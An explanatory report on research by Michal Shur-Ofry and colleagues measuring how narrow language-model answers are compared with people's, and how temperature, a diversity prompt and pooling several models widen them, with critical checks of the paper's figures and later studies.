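# Michal Shur-Ofry and colleagues on measuring and increasing the diversity of language-model answers

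## Why did a legal scholar set out to measure the diversity of AI answers?

Michal Shur-Ofry is a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In November 2024 she released a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her coauthors were Bar Horowitz-Amsalem, also of the Hebrew University, and Adir Rahamim and Yonatan Belinkov, computer scientists from the Technion. They have since revised the paper. They repeatedly asked several models questions with many good answers, such as which cities are worth visiting, and measured how widely the answers spread over different items, which they call output diversity. The models kept giving the same few famous names, while people gave a much wider range. Some simple changes made the models' answers considerably more diverse, though a single model's answers were generally still less diverse than people's.

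The project grew out of a legal argument. Since the winter of 2022–23, Shur-Ofry had been working on what happens to a society that gets much of its information from chatbots. Her answer rested on the expectation that chatbots favour whatever is already popular.

### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. During training, an algorithm runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it until it predicts the next word well. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for every word that could follow. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. Because there is usually some randomness, the same question can get different answers.

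*Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, which Shur-Ofry first circulated as a draft in 2023, argues that this procedure inherently favors what is popular. In her television example, the words "best" and "television series" probably occur near *The Sopranos* far more often than near some little-known Japanese series in the text that models learn from, so a model is more likely to continue with *The Sopranos*. Most of that text is presumably in English, which makes American and British titles even more likely.

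A few books, songs or series draw a large share of people's attention (the head), and a great many others draw a little each (the long tail). Shur-Ofry expected a model's answers to keep the head but lose much of the tail.

Popularity in the training text does not fully explain why models' answers are so narrow. A model that named series exactly in proportion to their frequency in the text would still name obscure ones occasionally. These would show up over thousands of answers, but no user sees that many. If a series has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being named, and ten people each ask once, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them hears of it. A low temperature makes rare titles even rarer. Alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developers want, also plays a part. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025)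 found that alignment shrinks what they call the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next steps open to a model as it writes. Next-word prediction, which Shur-Ofry emphasised most, is therefore only part of the cause.

### Accurate and still narrow

Much of the early worry about ChatGPT concerned false statements and invented references. Shur-Ofry argued that a chatbot can shape what people know and like even when its answers are entirely correct. She took the phrase "universe of thinkable thoughts" from writers on legal research, who had used it to describe how the indexing of case law steers what lawyers look for.

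Her best illustration comes from an Israeli television item in which a chef and a journalist tried cooking with ChatGPT. They asked for a kosher version of a recipe for spaghetti with meatballs and parmesan. ChatGPT told them to leave out the cheese, which is correct because kosher cooking does not mix meat with dairy. The chef, Ruthie Rousso, was surprised that it had not suggested replacing the meat instead, and saw a moral issue in the omission. Shur-Ofry repeated the exercise with a cheeseburger. The first answer recommended non-dairy cheese, and a veggie burger appeared only after she pressed for other options, so a user who accepted the first answer would not have seen the meatless one.

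She expects harm in three areas if this happens at scale. The first is cultural diversity, since exposure makes popular works more popular and leaves the rest further behind. The second is democratic debate. Here she draws on a view going back to John Stuart Mill, that contact with unfamiliar opinions and cultures makes people more tolerant and works against extremism. The third is collective memory. A later essay, *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory* (Shur-Ofry, 2025), explains this as a nation or community's shared recollection of its past, including events no living member saw. The same event can mean different things to different groups, and minorities in particular rely on such memories for an identity of their own. A chatbot that always names the same few historical figures leaves little room for those memories. The loss may be greater for a small language and culture,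 as Shur-Ofry argues about Israel in *Beyond Transparency*.

Television channels and search engines also favour the popular, but Shur-Ofry thinks chatbots will have a stronger effect. A page of search results shows users that thousands of other pages exist, even if they never open them, whereas a chatbot's single fluent paragraph hides the alternatives. People also tend to trust machines' answers, and trust them more when the machine converses like a person. Text that models produce ends up on the web and becomes training material for later models, so the narrowing could reinforce itself. She named the combined influence the "Multivac effect", after the all-knowing computer in Isaac Asimov's stories.

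All of this is a plausible prediction. She supports it largely with research on older media and on how people respond to automated systems, but the draft does not measure how narrow answers affect readers.

### Multiplicity and its two remedies

Shur-Ofry considered whether the main principles regulators were already writing for AI would make answers more diverse. Explainability, the duty to give reasons for a system's output, would do little, because a user who gets a good recipe has no reason to ask for an explanation. Rules against bias address discrimination against individuals, and recommending *The Sopranos* is clearly not discrimination. Security rules make answers more reliable but no broader. She also considered letting users tailor a chatbot to their own tastes. A fan of Scandinavian drama would then get a Scandinavian drama, but still as a single answer with no alternatives shown.

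So she proposed a further principle, multiplicity: AI systems should show users several options and narratives, or at least alert them that these exist, and encourage them to look further. The *Indiana Law Journal* published the final version of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* in 2025. The paper centres on two practical remedies.

One is multiplicity by design, which means building the principle into the product. Shur-Ofry modelled the idea on "privacy by design", which several regulators had already adopted. Some of her examples are modest features that ChatGPT already had, such as a button for regenerating an answer and some replies that opened by admitting that the question was a matter of taste. More ambitious steps would be to train models on material from more languages and cultures, or even to move away from next-word prediction. A statement from her university, Hebrew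 University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025), also lists a control that lets users raise the temperature.

The other remedy is what she calls second AI opinions. Users should be able to consult several competing models, as a patient might consult a second doctor. She acknowledged that few companies can afford the data and computing power needed to build such models, and raised the possibility of state funding, as with public broadcasting.

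Shur-Ofry considered two ways to give multiplicity legal force. The first relies on fiduciary duties, the obligations of loyalty and care that come with a position of trust. Providers might owe such duties to their users, and multiplicity could be one of them. But the harm builds up across a whole society, so a single user who received a useful answer would struggle to prove a breach. The second way avoids that problem by writing multiplicity directly into AI regulation and industry ethics codes.

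Most forms of multiplicity by design need models that can give a wider range of answers. A regenerate button is of little use if every press brings back Lincoln and Queen Victoria, though a notice that other answers exist would still work. Second opinions need models that differ from one another. If competing companies train their models on similar text by similar methods, the second opinion may repeat the first. Legal reasoning can't establish whether models meet either condition, and Shur-Ofry's own evidence in 2023 came only from ChatGPT.

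### The ChatGPT trials

She gathered that evidence in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Forty people in Israel, aged 18 to 55, each asked ChatGPT to name the three most important people of the nineteenth century. Half used her wording and half used their own. The answers contained 13 names in all. Abraham Lincoln, Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Charles Darwin each appeared in most of the answers, and the other nine, among them Karl Marx, Florence Nightingale and Ada Lovelace, came up less often. None was an Asian or African leader. The answers varied even when the wording was identical, so the model could produce more names than any one user would see.

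The second trial had 26 participants from Israel, the United States and South Africa, who asked: "What do you consider as the best television series in the past twenty years?" Every answer listed several series, although the question was about only one. Shur-Ofry counted each series named in an answer as one vote, and the 211 votes went to only 21 series. *The Sopranos*, *Game of Thrones* and *Breaking Bad* appeared in every answer, so together they received more than a third of the votes. All 21 series were Anglo-American.

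She made two comparisons to see whether people would have done any better. The first used a Facebook post in which a popular Israeli journalist had asked his followers for their favourite series, drawing 12,943 replies. She went through the replies in order, leaving out series from before the twenty-year period, until she again had 211 votes, which took 145 replies. They named 82 series, 26 of them from outside the Anglo-American world, including series from Israel, Spain, Turkey and South Korea.

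The gap is wide, but the two groups were not doing the same thing. The Facebook thread was mainly in Hebrew, which helps explain the Israeli titles. Its users could also read earlier replies before writing their own. Shur-Ofry points out that this normally pulls people toward popular choices and should have made the thread less varied. She does not discuss the difference in wording between "favourite", which invites personal taste, and "best", which invites an answer that others would accept.

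Her second comparison is smaller but cleaner, because the participants and ChatGPT answered an identically worded question. The 26 participants answered it themselves before turning to ChatGPT. Most named one series, and together they cast 28 votes for 18 different series, while ChatGPT's first 28 votes covered 11. The format, if anything, favoured ChatGPT. It named about eight series per answer, so its 28 votes came from only three or four lists, and a list does not normally repeat a title. On this evidence, though, the participants' choices were hardly more geographically diverse than ChatGPT's, since 17 of their 18 series were also Anglo-American and the other was the Israeli show *A Wonderful Country*.

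Shur-Ofry presented these figures as illustrations. They came from few participants, and she did not claim that they supported a statistically valid conclusion about the model's output. They also covered only one company's chatbot in its first weeks, so they could not show whether a competitor's chatbot would answer differently.

### From illustration to experiment

In the 2023 draft, Shur-Ofry thanks two of her later co-authors, Belinkov for comments and Horowitz-Amsalem for research assistance. She had also discussed the work that May at a joint AI workshop of the Technion and the University of Toronto. The group began collecting answers from models in July. Hebrew University describes the result as a "follow-on collaboration" that attempts to put her ideas into practice.

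According to the notes to the first version of the joint paper, Shur-Ofry and Belinkov conceived the study, worked out its methods and supervised it. Rahamim and Belinkov wrote the software, and Horowitz-Amsalem and Rahamim managed the data. All four took part in the investigation. Shur-Ofry wrote the first draft, which she and Belinkov edited. Funding came through the Technion pair: a grant from the Israel Science Foundation, an early-career fellowship from the Azrieli Foundation and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy.

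The joint study filled the main gaps in the trials. It covered eight models instead of one, so the researchers could compare them. They asked each model to name three influential people of the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting, and repeated each question ten times with the same wording and conditions. As well as counting the different names, they calculated entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the answers are spread across those names, because a count alone would not show whether one name dominated. They also tried to increase diversity by raising the temperature where they could, telling the models to answer from diverse perspectives, and combining the answers of several models, which was an experimental version of Shur-Ofry's second opinion.

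## How narrow were the models' answers compared with people's?

The researchers put the same three questions to every model:

- Can you list 3 influential persons from the nineteenth century?
- Can you list three good television series?
- Can you list three cities worth visiting?

Each question has many good answers but asks for exactly three, so models and people would give lists of the same length, unlike in Shur-Ofry's 2023 trials.

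The researchers used six of the eight models through a programming interface. These "API models" were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude Instant 1.1, AI21 Labs' J2-Mid and J2-Ultra, and MosaicML's MPT-Chat. They used the other two, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, through public chat pages and called them "UI models". They could set the temperature only for the API models, and chose a low value, 0.3, for the baseline.

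The researchers collected the answers between July 2023 and February 2024, and newer models have since replaced all eight. The companies may have altered some of the models during that period without announcing it. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because they were looking for general patterns rather than particular names.

Every model answered each question ten times under each set of conditions. Each answer was meant to list three items, and each item counted as one vote, so ten answers gave 30 votes, or slightly fewer if a model listed too few items. The researchers cleaned the answers by hand before counting. Otherwise, "Napoleon" and "Napoleon Bonaparte" would count as two people. Including later runs with other temperatures and wordings, there were 42 combinations of model and setting for each question, and about 3,780 votes across all questions.

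For the human baseline, Belinkov posted the questions on X, formerly Twitter, and the researchers used the answers of the first ten people who replied to each. Ten people naming three items each also makes 30 votes per question. One person named only one nineteenth-century figure instead of three, which left 28 votes for that question.

### Measuring the spread

An example shows why the researchers did not rely on a count of different items alone. Suppose a model names Lincoln and Napoleon in all ten answers, Darwin in nine and Queen Victoria in one. It has named four people, but nine users out of ten would hear the same three names. Entropy takes account of this. The formula is

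H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the votes that went to item i, and the sum runs over all the items. The result is in bits.

If a model names the same three people in all ten answers, each person gets a third of the votes. The base-2 logarithm of one third is −1.58, so each person contributes a third of 1.58 bits, for a total entropy of 1.58 bits. If all 30 votes go to different people, the entropy is log₂(30), or 4.91 bits, the maximum for 30 votes. The model with nine Darwins and one Victoria scores 1.74 bits. It would have scored 2 bits if the votes had been split equally among its four names.

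Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular items that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture than bits. Ecologists use the same idea to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. A score of 1.58 bits corresponds to three items and 4.91 bits to thirty. The 1.74 bits in the Darwin example correspond to 3.3 items, which describes that model better than a plain count of four.

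Different models named different items, so the researchers made one adjustment to the formula, called smoothing, to score every model against the same list. For each question, the list contained every answer that any model had produced under any setting. If a model had never named an item on the list, the researchers gave that item a tiny count, equal to one divided by the length of the list.

Smoothing can raise a score surprisingly far. Suppose the list has 100 names and a model has used only three. Each of the other 97 gets a hundredth of a vote, which adds less than one vote to the original 30. But rare items add a lot of entropy for their share of the votes, so the score rises from 1.58 bits to about 1.9. A list half as long gives almost the same result. A more diverse set of answers gains less, with 30 different names gaining under 0.2 bits.

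The adjustment therefore makes the narrowest models look slightly more diverse than they were. The human scores, however, fit the formula without smoothing. If people name 27 cities in 30 votes, three of them twice, the unsmoothed formula gives 4.71 bits, and the published human scores run from 4.6 to 4.7. Smoothing seems to have raised only the models' scores, by roughly 0.3 bits.

### The baseline results

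The gap between models and people was large on all three questions. The table shows how many different items appeared in about 30 votes.

| | Nineteenth-century figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| API models (average) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| UI models (average) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten people on X | 25 (of 28 votes) | 25 | 27 |

The API models named 4.3 historical figures on average, only a little above the minimum of three that a model would name if it always gave the same answer. If ten people had each asked one of these models for influential figures, they would typically have heard four or five names between them, whereas the ten people on X named 25.

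The models' answers were also less diverse than people's when measured by entropy. The models averaged roughly 2.1 to 2.6 bits, depending on the question and the group of models, against 4.6 to 4.7 for people. These entropies correspond to effective numbers of four to six equally popular items for the models and 24 to 26 for people.

One of these scores, the API models' entropy for cities, is 2.3 bits in the paper's first version and 2.9 in the revised version. The higher figure can't be right if the models named 5.2 cities on average. Entropy is greatest when every item gets the same number of votes, and for 5.2 items that maximum is about 2.4 bits. Some models named more cities than others, but averaging over them can only lower the maximum. Smoothing would raise the maximum to about 2.7, still below 2.9. The first version's 2.3 is consistent with the number of cities, so it is the figure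 to rely on.

The researchers found that every person, series and city in the baseline answers was a legitimate reply. The answers were correct but still narrow, which is the combination Shur-Ofry had worried about.

All the television series the models named at baseline came from the United States, Canada or Britain. Series that began before 2000 made up 11 per cent of the API models' choices and none of the UI models'. Among the historical figures, 9 per cent of the API models' choices were non-Western, and the UI models named no non-Western figures. "Western" covers North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, so a Russian novelist would have counted as non-Western. Scientists and technologists were the largest group of historical figures, at 42 per cent for the API models and 50 per cent for the UI models.

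Women made up 32 per cent of the UI models' historical figures, nearly twice the API models' 17 per cent. This doesn't show that the UI models named many different women, because a model that put the same woman in every list of three would reach 33 per cent. Cities were less concentrated geographically. The models' five or so cities lay in about five countries, so the models generally picked one famous city per country.

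### Ten people against one model

The most obvious objection to this comparison is that ten people have different upbringings and tastes, while ten answers from one model come from the same system and differ only because of randomness in its choice of words. One person asked the same question ten times might well name the same three cities every time.

The researchers accept that the two are not entirely equal and doubt that a perfect comparison is possible, but they reply that ten repetitions roughly imitate ten users bringing similar questions to the same chatbot. This is the right situation to imitate for Shur-Ofry's argument, because she is concerned with what a whole society gets to hear. If people who used to ask ten different friends all ask one chatbot instead, the relevant comparison is between the friends' answers and the chatbot's.

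The reply does limit what the numbers mean, however. They don't show that a model has a narrower range than an individual person, or what the model could produce if asked in another way. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on a large set of cognitive experiments, also separates a model's ordinary answers from what it can produce when asked differently. When its researchers ran a model repeatedly, its answers varied markedly less than people's. They also asked the model directly to predict how human answers would be distributed. In the vast majority of experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's prediction was closer to the real human distribution than its answers from ten repeated runs were, so the model had learned a good deal about how people differ that mostly didn't appear in its ordinary answers.

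Another way to deal with the objection is to compare many models with many people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) did this with standard tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the responses were. On every test, the models' responses were significantly closer to one another than people's were, partly because different models used many of the same words.

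*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a simpler task, listing words that begin with a given letter. The researchers built 1,000 simulated groups by mixing answers from several models. These groups produced 179 different words on average and 214 at most, while the human participants produced 476. Different words made up 10 per cent of all the words listed by the simulated groups and 27 per cent of those listed by people. The simulated groups also relied much more heavily than people on a few common words.

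Neither task is much like recommending a city, and both studies used different models from the eight in the joint study. But neither study compared people with one model asked repeatedly, and both still found a wide gap. So the gap can't be only a result of asking one model ten times.

### Who answered on X

The human baseline is the weakest part of the design. At most thirty people answered, ten per question, and all had seen a computer scientist's posts and chosen to reply. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is not representative, but argue that they wanted to measure how widely the answers spread, not which figures or cities people prefer. They add that earlier work on people's cultural choices, including the 2023 Facebook comparison, also found long tails.

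This defence is only partly convincing, because the spread also depends on who answers. Followers from many countries would name a wider range of cities than ten neighbours, but followers with the same profession and similar tastes might agree more than the general public. Nobody knows which effect was stronger here. The revised version also examines later replies in the threads and still reports that people's answers have a much longer tail. That makes it less likely that the first ten replies were unusually varied by chance, though the later replies came from users who had found the same threads.

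People replying on X could also read what others had written. Shur-Ofry's view that this reduces diversity relies on a 2006 experiment with an artificial cultural market, in which people who were clearly shown what others had chosen became more likely to choose the same. A public thread may work differently, because someone who sees that Darwin has already appeared twice may prefer to add a new name, to be helpful or to seem interesting.

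The votes give some reason to suspect this. Only three of the 28 votes for nineteenth-century figures repeated a name that someone had already given, which is surprisingly few for a question with such famous candidates. Shur-Ofry's 2023 participants, who answered on their own, named 18 different series in 28 votes, so ten of their votes were repeats. The comparison is rough because they were asked a different question.

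If people answering privately generally named only 18 different items in 28 votes, their entropy would be between 3.4 and 4.1 bits, depending on how the repeated votes fell. That is clearly lower than the 4.6 to 4.7 bits measured on X, but clearly higher than the models' 2.1 to 2.6. The X thread is therefore unlikely to have created the gap between people and models, though it may have exaggerated it.

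The X questions and the prompts to the models were both in English, which removes the difference in language that had mattered with the Facebook thread. Shur-Ofry also found films from 14 countries in the first thirty replies to an English-language thread about the best film on faith and religion. Questions about faith tend to draw foreign films, so this is weak evidence about television or cities, but it suggests that long tails are not unique to Israeli users.

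### A low temperature and a low ceiling

The researchers ran the API models at a low temperature, 0.3, which could itself have made their answers narrow. The UI models provide a partial check, because they ran at the temperatures their companies had chosen for the public. Their answers were slightly more diverse than the API models' but still far less diverse than people's.

The check is partial because OpenAI and Google did not publish those default temperatures, and because GPT-4 and Gemini were different models from the other six. The small difference could come from the temperature, the models or both. Still, the UI results are the better guide to what ordinary users saw, because most people used these systems through the chat page. Raising the API models' temperature made their answers more diverse, but single models' answers generally remained less diverse than people's.

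The last problem is the size of the human sample, which makes the gap look too small. Thirty votes can't contain more than 30 items or score above 4.91 bits, and people were already close to both limits. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) explains that the entropy formula requires the true probability of every item, but researchers have only a sample, so they use the observed shares instead. On average this underestimates the entropy, especially when many items have not yet appeared in the sample, as happens with a long tail.

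We can gauge how much was missing with a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The rule estimates the chance that the next vote will be for something new as the share of votes for items named exactly once. The 30 votes were spread over 27 cities, so at least 24 cities had a single vote. An eleventh person's choice of city would therefore have had about an 80 per cent chance of being new.

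The human score is best read as a minimum for this group of people. In samples of about 30 votes, people's answers were about five times as diverse as the models', with 24 to 26 effective items compared with four to six. That ratio applies only to samples of this size, and nobody has measured it with several hundred people and several hundred answers from each model.

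## What widened the answers, and by how much?

Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, tried three ways to make answers more diverse: raising the temperature, adding a short text to the prompt, and pooling the answers of several models. With each method, a user still gets three names, but different users should get different names more often.

### Raising the temperature

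At each step the model gives every possible next word a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every word the model could write next. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three names are possible.

| | Score | Probability at 0.3 | Probability at 1.0 |
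|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 3 | 96.4% | 66.5% |
| Charles Darwin | 2 | 3.4% | 24.5% |
| Florence Nightingale | 1 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the division changes nothing, so the software draws from the model's own probabilities. At 0.3, the division more than triples the gap between the scores, which the exponential function turns into a much larger advantage for Lincoln. Nightingale would come up about once in 11 draws at 1.0 and about once in 800 at 0.3.

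Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 nearly doubled the number of different items that the API models named. On average, the number per model rose from 4.3 to 7.8 for historical figures, from 5.7 to 11.0 for series, and from 5.2 to 9.8 for cities. Entropy for cities rose from 2.3 bits to 2.9, using the baseline from the paper's first version because the one in the revised version is faulty.

These averages combine models that differed widely. For series, the standard deviation across the six models was 7.7, so at least one model must have named 19 or more series and another eight or fewer.

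Even at the higher temperature of 1.0, errors made up only 0 to 2 per cent of the API models' output. The highest rate under any setting was 3 per cent, for the UI models' cities. The researchers counted an item as an error if it fell outside the category, such as a film in a list of series, and they did not ask the model to try again. Some answers at 1.0 also had fewer than three items. For historical figures, the API models produced 171 of a possible 180 votes at 1.0, compared with all 180 at 0.3.

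These error rates may not carry over to longer texts. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of why models' answers lack variety, points out that words which make no sense in a given place vastly outnumber those that do. Each has a tiny probability, but a higher temperature raises all of these probabilities, and their total grows much faster than that of the sensible but rare words. Suppose we add 10,000 nonsensical words to the example above, each with a score of −10. Together they would make up about 1.5 per cent of the draws at a temperature of 1.0, and 88 per cent at 2.0.

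Software can discard the least likely words before drawing the next one at random, but the study found no cutoff that kept answers both valid and diverse. Longer answers are also more likely to go wrong, because each added word is another chance for error. An essay of hundreds of words is therefore at greater risk than a list of three cities.

### The diversity prompt

The second measure added the words "answer from diverse perspectives" to the question. Earlier research had found that models can take on different personas. For example, when researchers ask a model to consider a particular country's perspective, its answers move closer to those of that country's population. Shur-Ofry and her coauthors therefore expected a simple request for diversity to have some effect.

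They put the words "Answer from diverse perspectives" before the question "Can you list three good television series?" in one version and after it in the other. In either position, the words can change the scores, because the model computes them from all the text so far. Temperature only changes how the software uses the scores.

With the temperature still at 0.3, the diversity prompt widened the answers less than the higher temperature had. The API models' average for historical figures rose from 4.3 to 5.3 when the prompt came before the question and to 6.7 when it came after. For cities, the average rose from 5.2 to 7.0 with the prompt in either position.

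The researchers put the overall gain at roughly 20 to 60 per cent, but television series are an exception. Putting the prompt before the question raised the average only from 5.7 series to 5.8. Entropy fell from 2.6 bits to 2.3, so the votes became more concentrated on the favourites.

The prompt had a larger effect on the UI models. Their average count of historical figures rose from 5.0 to 9.0 with the prompt before the question and to 7.5 with it after. For cities, the average rose from 5.5 to 8.5 and 7.5, respectively. The published entropy of 3.8 bits for the nine historical figures must be a mistake, since the maximum for nine names is 3.2 bits, or about 3.5 with smoothing, so the counts are more reliable here.

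By these counts, the prompt worked at least as well after the question as before it for the API models, but better before it for the UI models. A note in the paper mistakenly reverses this, contradicting both the main text and the table.

The evidence is too limited to show where users should put the prompt. There were only two UI models, and their average of 7.5 historical figures, with a standard deviation of 3.5, means that one named 11 and the other four. Each had named five without the prompt, so one of them named one fewer with it. The researchers also collected GPT-4's answers at different times, in July 2023 with the prompt after the question and in February 2024 with the prompt before it, so an unannounced change to the model could explain part of the difference.

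### Both measures together

Combining the diversity prompt with a temperature of 1.0 widened the answers much more than either did alone. The table shows how many different items the average API model named in about 30 votes.

| | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Prompt before question | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
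| Prompt before, temperature 1.0 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Prompt after, temperature 1.0 | 13.3 | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | 25 | 27 |

Raising the temperature and adding the prompt together widened the answers by more than the sum of their separate gains. For historical figures, the higher temperature alone added 3.5 names and the prompt after the question alone added 2.4, a total of 5.9, but the two together added 9.0. The same holds when the prompt comes before the question. The separate gains add up to 4.5 historical figures, 5.4 series and 6.4 cities, while the combined gains were 7.0, 8.6 and 8.3.

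The temperature formula suggests why. In the example of the three names, if the diversity prompt raises Nightingale's score from 1 to 2, level with Darwin's, her probability at a temperature of 0.3 rises from 0.1 per cent to only 3.3 per cent, because the low temperature still gives Lincoln nearly all the probability. At 1.0 it rises from 9 per cent to 21 per cent. The prompt makes more names plausible, but at a low temperature the model still rarely picks them. This explanation is likely but untested, because the researchers did not examine the scores inside the models.

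Even with both measures, a single model named only about half as many historical figures and cities as the people on X did, and 70 per cent as many series. The best average entropies were 3.4 bits for both historical figures and cities, and 4.0 for series. These correspond to about 11 and 16 equally popular items respectively, compared with 24 to 26 for people.

The gap may be smaller than it appears if the X thread exaggerated human diversity. API models averaged 17.5 series in 30 votes, close to the 18 in 28 votes from Shur-Ofry's 2023 participants, although the participants' question was worded differently.

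### Pooling several models

The third measure was to combine the answers of several models into one set. The researchers expected this to help because companies train their models on somewhat different text. Pooling the six API models gave about 180 votes for each question and the following numbers of different items.

| | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 17 | 14 |
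| Temperature 1.0 | 19 | 37 | 30 |
| Prompt before question | 16 | 22 | 19 |
| Prompt after question | 21 | 33 | 21 |
| Prompt before, temperature 1.0 | 33 | 58 | 44 |
| Prompt after, temperature 1.0 | 37 | 66 | 41 |

Pooling alone achieved little at baseline. The six models named an average of 4.3 historical figures each, which would have added up to about 26 names without any overlap, but together they produced only ten. This overlap was a problem for Shur-Ofry's idea of second AI opinions, because a user who consulted all six models would mostly have seen the same names again.

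The models still overlapped heavily with both measures in place. Their separate lists of historical figures totalled 80 names, but the pool contained 37 different names. The pool still grew because each model's list was longer. The two UI models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Together they named eight historical figures, 11 series and nine cities at baseline, and 16 figures, 18 series and 22 cities with the diversity prompt before the question. The results with the prompt come closest to what an ordinary user of two chat pages could have obtained.

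The largest pools appear more diverse than the answers from the ten people on X, but they contained about 180 votes and the human samples about 30, and a larger sample nearly always turns up more rare items. People's lists were still growing quickly when the researchers stopped counting. In the supplementary check of later replies on X, three more people named nine historical figures, seven of them new. This brought the human total to 32 different names in 37 votes, compared with 37 names in 180 votes for the six models. For cities, four more people brought the total to 35 different cities in 42 votes.

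A fair test would repeatedly draw 30 votes at random from the pool and average the number of different items in each draw. The paper does not report such a test, but its totals are enough to calculate the highest possible average, which occurs when every item in the pool has an equal share of the votes. Even then, 30 votes would contain on average about 22 of the 37 historical figures, 26 of the 66 series and 23 of the 44 cities.

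With equal numbers of votes, therefore, the pooled models would still be less diverse than the people on X for historical figures and cities. For series, the upper limit of 26 is just above the human score of 25, but the real result would almost certainly be lower because the votes were far from evenly split. The pool's entropy was 5.1 bits, while an even split among 66 series would give 6.0. The paper's text gives 60 series and its table gives 66, but the difference hardly changes the calculation.

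Pooled entropy exceeded the human figure only for television series, where it reached 4.8 bits with the prompt before the question and 5.1 with it after, compared with 4.6 for people. The best pooled scores for historical figures and cities were 4.2 and 4.3 bits, below the human scores of 4.6 and 4.7. Sample size affects even the television result, because the maximum possible entropy rises from 4.91 bits for 30 votes to 7.49 for 180.

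The two versions of the paper describe these results differently. The abstract of the first version said that a combination of the measures brought the models' diversity up to that of humans, and its discussion made clear that this had required pooling. The revised version says that the measures can substantially increase diversity but that "single-model outputs generally remain less diverse than the human baseline". The revised claim fits the results much better, because the original one held only for television, and only when 180 model votes were compared with 30 human ones.

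### More names from the same places

A longer list can still come from a narrow part of the world, so the researchers also classified the models' answers by origin. Series from outside the United States, Canada and Britain made up between 0 and 3 per cent of the models' television choices under every setting, so the much larger pool of 66 series was still almost entirely English-language.

The choice of historical figures changed more, though unevenly. Women made up 17 per cent of the API models' choices at baseline, 21 per cent at the higher temperature, 25 per cent with the diversity prompt after the question, and 30 per cent with both. Placing the prompt before the question had much less effect, with women at only 22 per cent even at the higher temperature. The share of non-Western figures fell from 9 per cent at baseline to 5 per cent at the higher temperature alone, but rose to 12 per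 cent when the diversity prompt was also added after the question.

The mix of occupations did not become more balanced. At baseline, 42 per cent of the API models' choices were scientists and technologists, 34 per cent were politicians and other leaders, and 24 per cent were figures from culture and the humanities, such as writers, artists and philosophers. With both measures applied and the prompt placed after the question, politicians and other leaders rose to 51 per cent, scientists and technologists fell to 25 per cent, and figures from culture and the humanities stayed at 24 per cent.

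The models' choices of city spread more clearly across countries. The average API model chose cities in about five countries at baseline and 11 with both measures. The models already tended to pick one famous city per country, so each new city was likely to add a country.

The temperature formula helps explain why the series stayed so heavily English-language. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the model's scores but never changes their order. If a Korean drama ranks below sixty American and British series at 0.3, it still ranks below them at 1.0. The diversity prompt can change the order, but "diverse perspectives" doesn't mention language or country, so a model can satisfy it with a comedy, a crime drama and a documentary from the same country. A request for series from different countries might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one. They accept that widening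 the content of the answers is harder than lengthening the list, and suggest that more advanced methods may be needed.

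## Do later studies support the findings and the policy advice?

### Are newer models still narrow?

Newer models have replaced the eight in the joint study, but they still favour a few answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026, and each answered every request eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses.

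Parikh also had a firmer human baseline than the X threads. Psychologists had already published figures on which example people name first in each of 20 categories. The participants were American undergraduates from around 2004, so neither chatbots nor posts on X could have influenced them. On average, the most popular answer made up 36 per cent of the students' first responses and 69 per cent of the models' answers. When asked for fruits, 14 per cent of students named orange first, but models named it in three of 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named their own.

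The two groups did slightly different tasks, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. The result still supports the joint study's main finding, with far more models and a human sample that has different weaknesses.

It is harder to say whether models are becoming more or less diverse. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that diversity had increased. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, to write about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded requests per topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million factual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They measured diversity as the effective number of equally common claims, calculated from entropy as for the cities and television series.

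In every model family except Qwen, newer versions generally made a wider range of claims. But larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. Every model was also less diverse than a simple web search. On average, the effective number of claims was 3,110 in the top 40 Google results for a topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model.

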